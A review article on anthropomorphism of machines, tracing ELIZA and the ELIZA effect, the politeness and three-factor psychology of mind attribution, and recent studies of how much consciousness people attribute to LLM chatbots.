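# Anthropomorphism: how people attribute minds to machines, from ELIZA to large language models

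## ELIZA and the ELIZA effect, 1966–1995

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, intentions, motives or emotions to something that is not human. People do it to pets, storms and cars, and since the 1960s they have done it to computer programs that answer them in English. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who in 2007 proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize, distinguish it from describing behaviour. "The dog is affectionate" describes how the animal behaves, while "The dog loves me" infers a mind behind the behaviour, and only the second counts as anthropomorphism. The definition applies whether or not the inference is correct, so why people attribute minds to machines is a separate question from whether they are right.

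The machines now in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to act as conversational assistants. The dispute goes back decades before LLMs, to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. ELIZA makes a good first case because it follows rules that a person wrote by hand and anyone can read, whereas an LLM picks up its patterns from text.

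### How ELIZA produces a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program chooses which keyword to respond to. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a list of keywords. Keywords can have ranks, and the program drops a keyword if it finds a higher-ranked one later in the sentence. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Without ranks, the program would respond to "I", which comes first, and would only return the sentence to the user. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and the program asks who in particular. The top rank in his published script, 50, goes to "computer" and "machine", which can prompt the question DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.

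Each keyword comes with decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule comes with reassembly rules, which build a reply out of the parts. Take "It seems that you hate me". The decomposition rule is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and the rule cuts it into (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate" and (4) "me". The reassembly rule is

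(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 means "put part 3 here". Out comes WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The program would have done the same with "admire", or with a nonsense word, since nothing in the rule depends on what part 3 means. If the sentence had lacked "me", the template would have failed and the program would have tried the keyword's next one.

That version is slightly simplified. In the script at the end of the paper, the program replaces "you" with "I" and "me" with "you" as it reads the input, so the template it uses is (0 I 0 YOU). The program rotates through half a dozen reassembly rules for this template, so that users who repeat themselves do not get the same answer twice in a row.

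When a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints an all-purpose remark such as PLEASE GO ON, but sometimes it returns to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second transformation of that sentence and stores it. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, the user complains early on, "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later the user types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and the program asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program printed a stored sentence because it found no keyword, but the reply reads like a therapist's insight.

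ELIZA's simple rules could sustain a conversation only if one speaker needed to know very little, so Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting. His DOCTOR script made the program reply roughly as a follower of Carl Rogers might, encouraging patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum observed that the psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

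Weizenbaum's main psychological claim is that the patient makes that assumption, whether or not it is true, and that it sustains the patient's sense of being understood. Users also credit the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He acknowledged that the script's writer had put a little knowledge into it, since the rule that turns "Everybody hates me" into a question about someone in particular rests on a hypothesis about how people talk. He also did not think that users would defend the impression for ever. An odd reply might at first make the partner seem deeper than before, but once users had made too many excuses for such replies, or their excuses contradicted each other, the whole image could collapse.

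In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers that if the published dialogue seemed smooth, they had supplied the smoothness themselves, because every machine reply except the last responds only to the line just before it. The paper also reports that new users were told to imagine a problem of the sort people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and on no account to leave the role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. At least some early users were therefore playing a part under instruction, so it is hard to know how much of the apparent belief in their conversations was acting.

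### The secretary

The most famous of these users was Weizenbaum's secretary, who was not following a script, as far as anyone knows. In the 1967 account, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to talk with it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum offered the story as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, then immediately complained that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings.

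Weizenbaum later gave a darker account in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the passage quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), he recalls being startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He concludes that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

"Delusional" is a strong word for what the secretary did. She may have felt that the program understood her. But she may also have begun to type something personal and not wanted her employer to read it, as she might not have wanted him to read her diary, and that would not mean she thought the program understood her. Weizenbaum does not report what she typed, or that he asked her what she made of the program. Later accounts differ from the 1967 one. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he asked her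 to sit down at the keyboard, whereas in the 1967 account she was the one who asked, and he mentions looking over her shoulder. In IEEE Spectrum's version, she insisted that he leave so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. That is a natural reading of her request, but the 1967 account gives no reason for it.

Berry and Ciston point out that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the published dialogue, who says her boyfriend made her come there. They therefore attribute the young lady's words to the secretary. Weizenbaum mentions the two separately. An informant who worked with him in the 1980s told the researchers that the two were the same woman, but the researchers could not confirm it. For a while, the researchers wondered whether the women were composites, or even a running joke at MIT. In August 2024 they added that they now believed, with a high degree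 of certainty, that they knew the secretary's name.

The dialogue itself is less reliable. In a version dated 22 March 1965, the user agrees with her boyfriend ("He's right. I am unhappy.") and hopes to get along better with her father, and no mother appears. In the 1966 version, she says "It's true" and hopes to get along with her mother. The archive also holds transcripts that Weizenbaum edited by hand. There is better evidence for the program's replies. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they took an early version of the original code, found in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021, and got it running in December 2024 on an emulation of the IBM computer he had used. Given the user's side of the 1966 dialogue, it produced the published replies in all but two places, and the researchers attribute both failures to features that this version lacked. The program could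 therefore do what Weizenbaum said it did, though it is much less certain what any one person typed to it.

The secretary's reaction is also puzzling in light of what Weizenbaum wrote at the start of his 1966 paper. He remarked that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". He hoped the paper would do this to ELIZA. Yet his secretary had watched him build the program and, in his reading of the story, its magic still worked on her.

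Weizenbaum's secretary may have reacted to ELIZA as she did because she didn't know its rules. She had watched him program it, but neither account says that she knew how it worked. IEEE Spectrum states that users' sense of intimacy survived Weizenbaum's explanations, which would rule this out, but it doesn't say who the users were or what he told them. It seems more likely that learning the rules changes people's judgment of whether the program is intelligent, but may have much less effect on how they react when it asks about their mothers, just as people cry at films they know are acted.

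Anecdotes are not enough to show which of these readings is right. Nobody counted how many users reacted as the secretary did, or compared them with people who had talked to a cruder program. Weizenbaum had outlined a proper test in 1966. He suggested making ELIZA perform worse step by step to find the point at which users stopped believing in it, varying the instructions they got at the start, and telling some of them that they were talking to a machine to see what they came to believe about it. He also reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. They made a different mistake from the one he ascribed to his secretary, who knew that she was typing to a program.

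Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what machines print, that he never meant to write a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was only a demonstration. Shrager points to the full title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and to an archived outline for a companion paper on experiments about misunderstanding. He also cites a 1962 article on a program for the board game gomoku, in which Weizenbaum proposed, with some sarcasm, measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program's author by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

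Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study two-person conversation, but the program became famous through copies that played the therapist. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote one that spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another for home computers.

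Shrager argues persuasively that ELIZA had a real research purpose and that almost everyone forgot it. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, likewise describes ELIZA as a provocative probe into human-machine communication. But research was probably not its only purpose. Much of the 1967 paper is about making the program useful, with one script that does geometry and another that quizzes a student on how to synchronize distant clocks. This suggests that Weizenbaum also wanted machines to converse better.

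### The psychiatrists, and a name for the effect

The reaction of professionals may have surprised Weizenbaum most. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he called many of the psychiatrists he dealt with "instant converts" and said that they kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use, though the Massachusetts General group was more cautious. The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby planned to try conversational programs on real patients. In 1967 Weizenbaum was unenthusiastic but not hostile. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field and that the technical problems would delay any such use for a very long time.

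The psychiatrists' enthusiasm is weak evidence that they anthropomorphized ELIZA, because a doctor can think a program would help patients without thinking it understands them. Such a doctor does have to accept that a machine could do some of a therapist's work, which bears on the larger worry of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. He argued that computers had strengthened older pressures pushing people towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of themselves. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) summarizes Weizenbaum's conclusion as a call for limits on what people ought to give computers to do. This is a moral claim, so a more capable program would not refute it.

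Weizenbaum described the ELIZA effect, but the name came later according to Berry and Ciston, although IEEE Spectrum credits him with it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. For example, a naive customer might think a cash machine that displays THANK YOU is grateful. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, in *Life on the Screen*, described a more general tendency to treat responsive programs "as more intelligent than they really are". She thought very small amounts of interactivity were enough to set it off, whereas Hofstadter's effect requires none.

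Both definitions treat the ELIZA effect as a mistake, through the phrases "than is warranted" and "than they really are". Epley and colleagues' definition of anthropomorphism does not require a mistake. The difference hardly matters for ELIZA, because the program is only 411 lines long by the count in Software Heritage's *ELIZA*, its script fills a few printed pages, and anyone can compare the understanding that a user reads into a reply with the rule that produced it. When nobody can inspect a program's workings in this way, calling a user's reaction an instance of the ELIZA effect presupposes that the user is wrong.

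## When and why people anthropomorphize, 1944–2024

In the first psychological study of anthropomorphism, in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes and asked them what was happening. Waytz (2013) reports in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* that 29 of 30 viewers described a human drama in which the shapes had intentions, motives and feelings. Heider later explained that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to anyone who sees only movements, and that viewers make sense of the events by attributing motives to the shapes.

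Presumably none of those viewers believed that a triangle could be angry. The experimenters had asked them to describe a film, and it is easier to tell the story of a quarrel than to list the shapes' positions. The experiment shows how readily people use mentalistic language, words such as "wants" and "knows", for things they would call mindless if asked, but it provides little evidence about what else accompanies that language.

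### Politeness to computers

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues studied whether people still follow rules of politeness when they know they are using a computer. Their 1994 experiment relies on the familiar rule that if a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you answer more kindly than if somebody else asks.

Heyselaar (2023) describes the design of the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). A computer taught each of 30 Stanford undergraduates 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave them a 12-question test, told every student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. The researchers had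 removed nearly everything that might suggest a person. The program had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

Students who rated a computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on the study's index, while those who rated it on a different machine gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Yet the students used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs.

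From this and similar experiments, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in *The Media Equation* that the tendency to treat media like real life applies to everyone and that "thinking will not make it go away". They argued that for most of human history only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social cues and have had no time to evolve an exception for computers. They distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. A student can, for example, be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

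Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, leaving out the paper condition, and found no difference. Both groups averaged 5.7, with a standardized difference of −0.03. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, and the new sample was large enough to detect one a third that size, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate. The study could still have missed a small effect.

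Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to new technology and stop when it becomes familiar. That may be right, but the replication cannot distinguish it from the possibility that the original experiment, with ten students per condition, greatly overestimated the effect. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. Both of the new averages are close to the polite group's average in 1994, but a comparison of raw scores across three decades and two countries is weak evidence.

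Other attempts to replicate the politeness result have not succeeded either. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted the experiment from Nass, Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) for robots, and their data did not support the hypotheses. Heyselaar did not retest other social responses listed in *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers animated conversational agents, such as users preferring computers that flatter them and cooperating more with a computer on their own colour-coded team. The claim that the effect holds for every group, regardless of experience, now looks hard to defend.

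### The three-factor theory

Unlike Reeves and Nass, who wanted to explain why everybody responds socially to machines, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo wanted to explain why people often don't. A driver who usually starts the car without a thought may plead with it on a cold morning. In *On seeing human* (2007), the three psychologists proposed that anthropomorphism varies with three things: the knowledge of humans that a person applies to the object (elicited agent knowledge), the wish to understand and predict the object (effectance motivation), and the wish for social contact (sociality motivation).

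They treat anthropomorphism as ordinary inductive inference, in which people reason about something unfamiliar from something they know well. People know human beings best, especially themselves, so knowledge of humans comes to mind first when they meet a puzzling object. People may then correct this knowledge using what they know about that kind of object, and apply what remains. A person who knows nothing about engines, or who is too tired or busy to think about them, will correct less. The three factors affect how strongly knowledge of humans comes to mind, how much of it remains after correction, and how willing the person is to apply it.

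For each factor, the theory predicts differences between individuals, situations, stages of development and cultures. For example, under elicited agent knowledge, people high in need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, should anthropomorphize less because they are more likely to get as far as the correction. Under effectance motivation, people should anthropomorphize a thing more if they expect to deal with it again. Under sociality motivation, chronically lonely people should anthropomorphize more than people with plenty of company.

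Researchers have used Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, in their studies. When the alarm sounds, Clocky rolls off the nightstand and its owner has to catch it. Suppose the owner lives alone and is lonely. Clocky moves by itself and seems to be running away, as a person might, so the owner draws on knowledge of people to understand it. The owner doesn't know how the clock chooses its direction and so has little with which to correct that first impression, whereas an engineer who had designed the steering would have a great deal. Effectance also matters, because the owner will have to catch the clock again tomorrow, and "it likes to hide under the bed" suggests where to look. If Clocky took the same route every morning, the owner could learn the route and wouldn't need that explanation. A lonely owner also has a reason to let the impression stand, since a clock with a personality is some company.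 The theory predicts that people in a busy household would anthropomorphize the same clock less.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory, which has no rule for how much each factor counts or how the three combine. If a lonely engineer treats Clocky as a machine, the theory's defenders can say that knowledge outweighed loneliness, and if the engineer gives it a name, they can say that loneliness outweighed knowledge. Only experiments that vary one factor and hold the others constant can show the theory to be wrong, and evidence for one factor does not support the other two.

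The theory offers a way to reconcile the politeness experiments. If people correct their first impressions with what they know about machines, people who grew up with computers should correct more than students did in 1994. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, similarly expect that people may attribute many human qualities to robots at first and fewer as they learn how the robots work. They also distinguish how humanlike a designer has made a robot from what people attribute to it, because the same feature can prompt different inferences. If a robot with eyes backs away when someone approaches, one observer may think it is frightened and another may think it is being polite.

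### Voices and unpredictable gadgets

Waytz, Joy Heafner and Epley tested the effect of humanlike cues in a driving simulator. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, some participants drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car named Iris, with a woman's voice. Riders with Iris rated the car as more intelligent and more trustworthy than the other two groups did, and their heart rates and startle responses were lower. Epley concludes that a voice, a name and a gender are enough to make people attribute a mind to a machine. But Iris also gave riders useful information, for example that another car had turned into the lane and that Iris was going to slow down. Riders may have relaxed because they knew what the car was about to do, which they could also have learned from a plain text display.

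The evidence for effectance is broader. Waytz describes an experiment in which people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who controlled the magnet rarely talked about the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't control it did so significantly more often. In another experiment, people played money games against an unknown opponent. When they lost or got an unfair share, they were more likely to think they had faced an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. People who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot also anthropomorphized it more than those who expected a predictable one.

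Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested the idea most thoroughly, with five studies of computers, gadgets and robots. In the first, people whose computers malfunctioned more often also credited them with more of a mind. This is weak evidence on its own, since people who see a mind in their computer may simply remember more of its failures. Three further studies avoided that problem by presenting gadgets or robots as predictable or unpredictable, and each time people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain scans also showed that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions that people use to think about other people's minds. Epley took the scans to suggest that describing a gadget as having "a mind of its own" may be more than a metaphor. The scans are good evidence that people think about erratic gadgets in something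 like the way they think about people, but they don't show whether those people would sincerely say that the gadget had a mind.

An unpredictable machine could also seem humanlike because people are unpredictable too. The gadget would then make people think of humans, and their wish to understand it might have nothing to do with the result. The fifth study addresses this objection fairly well. Everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphized the robot more, even though the money changed only how much they wanted to predict correctly.

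In another study, people wrote about four things, including a puppy and a mobile alarm clock, describing two in human terms and two objectively. They felt that they could better understand and predict the two they had humanized. Waytz admits that this shows only a feeling of mastery. Nobody had tested whether a chess player who thinks of the computer as wanting to win is any more likely to beat it. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out that the effect also makes a simple correlation between anthropomorphism and predictability hard to interpret, because unpredictability leads people to anthropomorphize and anthropomorphizing makes things seem more predictable.

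### Loneliness

Epley has said that people anthropomorphize above all for social reasons. The best-known evidence comes from Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo's *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In the first of its three studies, people who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire attributed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky. In the other two, the researchers used film clips and other methods to make people feel lonely. These participants reported more belief in supernatural beings such as ghosts and God, and were more likely to describe animals as considerate or sympathetic. Other unpleasant feelings did not have the same effect, which suggests that loneliness itself was responsible.

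Later papers often combine these results. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, for example, cites experimental research as showing that both chronic and induced loneliness lead people to humanize pets and technological devices. But in the 2008 paper, only the first study covered gadgets, and it did not induce loneliness. The original evidence for machines was therefore a correlation, and lonely people may differ from others in many other ways.

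Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci came closer to an experiment on machines in 2016. They asked some of their 178 online participants to think and write about someone close to them whom they trusted, and the rest about an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including a runaway alarm clock. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, participants who had thought about someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less. Lonelier participants anthropomorphized them more, as in a considerably smaller 2008 study. Attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and a sensitivity to rejection, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

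A much larger study then failed to find the correlation with loneliness. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness, anthropomorphism of gadgets and pets, and belief in supernatural beings in 885 American online participants. The study was a registered report: reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, so the researchers could not choose an analysis to get the result they wanted. They described the support for a link with chronic loneliness as "weak-to-no". A sample of that size would usually detect a correlation as small as 0.1, which is too weak to predict much about a particular lonely person.

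The replication has problems of its own. Answering a reviewer in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* (Peer Community in Registered Reports), the researchers acknowledge that many responses were at the bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no mind, there is hardly any variation left for loneliness to explain. They could not tell whether scores had been as low in 2008, because the original paper did not report the averages for gadgets. The different measures of anthropomorphism also correlated poorly with one another, so they may not measure the same thing. The researchers also used the original gadgets, which had become dated. They argue that critics would have objected either way, because if they had updated the gadgets and still found nothing, someone would have said that the study was no longer a replication.

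Those problems make the null result less decisive, but it still counts as evidence. The same study found that people anthropomorphized gadgets less when they thought the gadgets more controllable, as the effectance part of the theory predicts, so the gadget ratings could detect at least some relationships. This one was somewhat easier to detect than a link with loneliness, because people rated both the controllability and the humanness of the same gadgets, and answers about the same object tend to be correlated. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the ratings as too crude to count against an effect of loneliness while accepting them as support for effectance.

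The replication therefore weakens the prediction that chronically lonely people anthropomorphize more, which had been the most popular evidence for sociality motivation. It did not test whether making people lonely has an effect, so Chambers (2024) describes it as a partial replication in the editor's recommendation of the study, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*. Chambers adds that later attempts to induce loneliness had produced mixed results. The replication also did not repeat Bartz's experiment with reminders of close relationships. That experiment is now the best evidence that social needs affect how people see gadgets, and it needs a replication of its own. The replication did not test elicited agent knowledge either. The factor that Epley put first now has the least secure support of the three.

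### Agency and experience

All of these studies measure how much people anthropomorphize. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied what kind of mind people attribute when they do. They had people compare characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on mental capacities such as feeling pain, planning and self-control. The answers fell along two dimensions, which Waytz, Gray and colleagues call experience (sensations and feelings) and agency (making plans and carrying them out) in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*. The robot scored in the middle on agency and near zero on experience.

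Researchers working on other questions have found similar pairs of dimensions. Studies of how people judge one another, for example, repeatedly find warmth, which resembles experience, and competence, which resembles agency. The two dimensions are therefore less likely to be an artifact of one questionnaire. But they describe how people perceive minds, so a robot's low score for experience is not evidence about what the robot feels.

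The difference matters morally because people tend to hold things with agency responsible for what they do, and to grant rights to things with experience. They may therefore blame a machine that seems able to plan but not to feel, without sympathizing with it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites a survey in which most respondents saw agency in computers, and some held a computer responsible for errors. Gray and Wegner have also suggested that very humanlike robots disturb people because the robots seem to have agency without experience, and so an incomplete mind. Researchers have offered other explanations, including that such robots remind people of death.

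The two dimensions distinguish cases that the word "anthropomorphism" groups together. ELIZA's users credited the program with insight and reasoning, which are closer to agency, whereas Hofstadter's customer credits the cash machine with a feeling, gratitude. The dimensions may also help explain why the measures in the loneliness replication agreed so poorly. One person may believe in a God who plans but doubt that a dog does much more than feel. Another may have no religion but be sure that their dog loves them, and neither need attribute a mind to an alarm clock.

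## What people attribute to LLM chatbots, 2022–2026

An LLM can write pages of new and relevant text on almost any subject, whereas ELIZA mostly gave users their own sentences back. Until a few years ago only people could write like that, so readers were used to treating fluent language as the product of someone's thoughts. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to see a mind behind such text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They point out that Descartes already treated the apt use of words as the only reliable outward sign of thought. He allowed that a machine might produce particular utterances in response to particular triggers, but not that it could suit its words to endlessly varied circumstances. ELIZA is much like the machine he described, but an LLM is not. In terms of the three-factor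 theory, an LLM's text brings knowledge of humans strongly to mind, and most users know too little about how the model works to correct for it.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues summarize, say that the sense of talking to somebody soon disappears with ELIZA, much as Weizenbaum expected, but persists with an LLM. Freire and colleagues object that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations. This is not a strong objection on its own, since people also make mistakes when they talk for hours, and a wrong answer can sound as human as a right one. Their better objection is that a lasting impression need not be warranted, because a program that gives its users fewer reasons for doubt may simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. That does not show that the users are wrong, and Freire and colleagues do not claim that it does.

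Developers deliberately strengthen the impression of a mind. In ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss explain that a "raw" LLM, which only continues a text, might treat a user's question as dialogue from a crime novel and describe the speaker's murder next. They argue that few people would think such a program conscious, and that the impression arises once developers have steered the model to play a helpful assistant.

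Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations and in answers to 100 prompts of their own. Some imply thought ("I think"), some courtesy ("I apologize for the confusion") and some feeling ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). The list includes disclaimers, because a reply that begins "As an AI language model, I" still seems to come from a speaker. The catalogue doesn't show how common each behaviour is, because the researchers chose half of the ChatGPT replies for containing words such as "I" and "you", and wrote the prompts to bring out human-like behaviour.

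### How much consciousness people attribute

The best-known figure comes from a July 2023 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024. They asked people in the United States whether ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience, and the University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds thought such tools had "some degree of consciousness". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further, reporting that most people believe LLMs have conscious experiences "just like humans".

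The survey doesn't support that. Its scale ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), and the two-thirds included anyone who answered 2 or more. The average answer was about 26. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. 57% answered above 1, but the average was 21.5, and half answered 6 or less. Someone who answers 6 may think ChatGPT is probably not conscious, rather than that it is slightly conscious. The participants also rated ChatGPT at an average of 59 for capacities such as memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. The robot in the 2007 study of agency and experience received a similar pattern of ratings.

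In the 2023 survey, people who used such tools more often also attributed more consciousness to them, and *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a similar correlation. But in 2024, Colombatto and colleagues found no clear relationship between attributed consciousness and the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, though they did find one for social applications such as Replika, which offers users an artificial companion. So using a chatbot may not itself change how people see it. People already inclined to think that a program could be a companion may be the ones who download one.

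A newer study by the philosophers Louis Longin and Ophelia Deroy and their colleagues, published in *Cognition*, seems to contradict the surveys. According to idw's *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (2026), a press release from LMU Munich, 1,092 participants read short scenarios whose main character responded more or less strongly to its surroundings, such as noises or other people's emotions. Some participants read about an AI and others about a human who behaved the same way. The more responsive the character, the more conscious and aware participants judged it to be. Yet they rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. Awareness ratings largely followed the same pattern for the AI and the human.

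*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a preprint on a very similar set of experiments with 719 participants in the UK, shows that people's ratings of awareness depend on whether they are also asked about consciousness. When people rated awareness alone, they gave higher ratings to more responsive humans and machines alike. When they rated the two side by side, they judged highly responsive machines to be less aware than equally responsive humans. Being asked about consciousness apparently reminds people of a difference between humans and machines that they otherwise ignore.

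The American surveys and the Munich study are compatible because they measured different things. Colombatto's figures include everyone who does not rule consciousness out, whereas Longin's team compared an AI with a person. Someone who gives ChatGPT a 6 belongs to the majority who allow it some consciousness, but would presumably give a human being something close to 100. The choice of word also matters, since a survey about awareness would probably have produced even more striking headlines. A survey cited by ScienceAlert used another criterion and found that roughly one in three chatbot users had thought their chatbot might be conscious.

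It may also matter that Longin's participants read about an AI instead of chatting with one, because a description contains none of the apologies and encouragement that Karami and colleagues catalogued. There is less evidence for this explanation. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing as few as three of its answers. In their own study, however, participants who had just completed 40 rounds of a quiz with advice labelled as ChatGPT's rated its consciousness only a little higher than those who had not (24 against 19), and the difference could be due to chance.

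Deroy suggests that people may describe AI in mental terms only because they have no better words, as Heider and Simmel's viewers presumably did with the triangles. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none, especially when the systems used language and responded to them. But some people mean it, at least partly. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that Anthropic's chatbot Claude might be conscious, because he found its abilities hard to make sense of without some inner experience. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying that when he suspects Claude isn't conscious, he keeps quiet "for fear of hurting her feelings". Reeves and Nass described the same kind of politeness to computers, but unlike their students, Dawkins thought the computer might be conscious. Technical knowledge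 doesn't prevent such attributions. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient. Both Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

### What makes a chatbot seem human

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested how people respond to changes in a chatbot's manner. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a version of Google's Gemini about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy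 (seeming to share the feeling) in the same way.

Participants rated the warmest chatbot 1.3 points more human-like than the coldest on a seven-point scale. Competence made no significant difference. Affective empathy raised the rating by about half a point and cognitive empathy by slightly less. Most of each increase came between the minimal and medium levels, so ordinary politeness was enough to produce most of the effect. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal topics amplified the effects, but topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between two topics was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

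The result for competence seems to count against the idea that LLMs seem human because they are clever. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* similarly reports that an AI seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less so when its text heavily emphasized knowledge, though participants fell into seven groups that weighed such features differently. Ability may still help explain the contrast with ELIZA. Even the least competent version of Gemini presumably wrote fluent English, and a program may need fluency before its warmth can have any effect.

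What people hear about chatbots also affects which mental capacities they attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and a third presented them as potential companions with intentions. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities.

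Viewers of the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities that the researchers labelled emotional, which also included having intentions and holding beliefs (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities stayed just above 1 in every group. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard, though some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the same effect in 604 new participants. The effect is reliable but modest, since even after the companion video the average rating for emotional capacities was close to the bottom of the scale.

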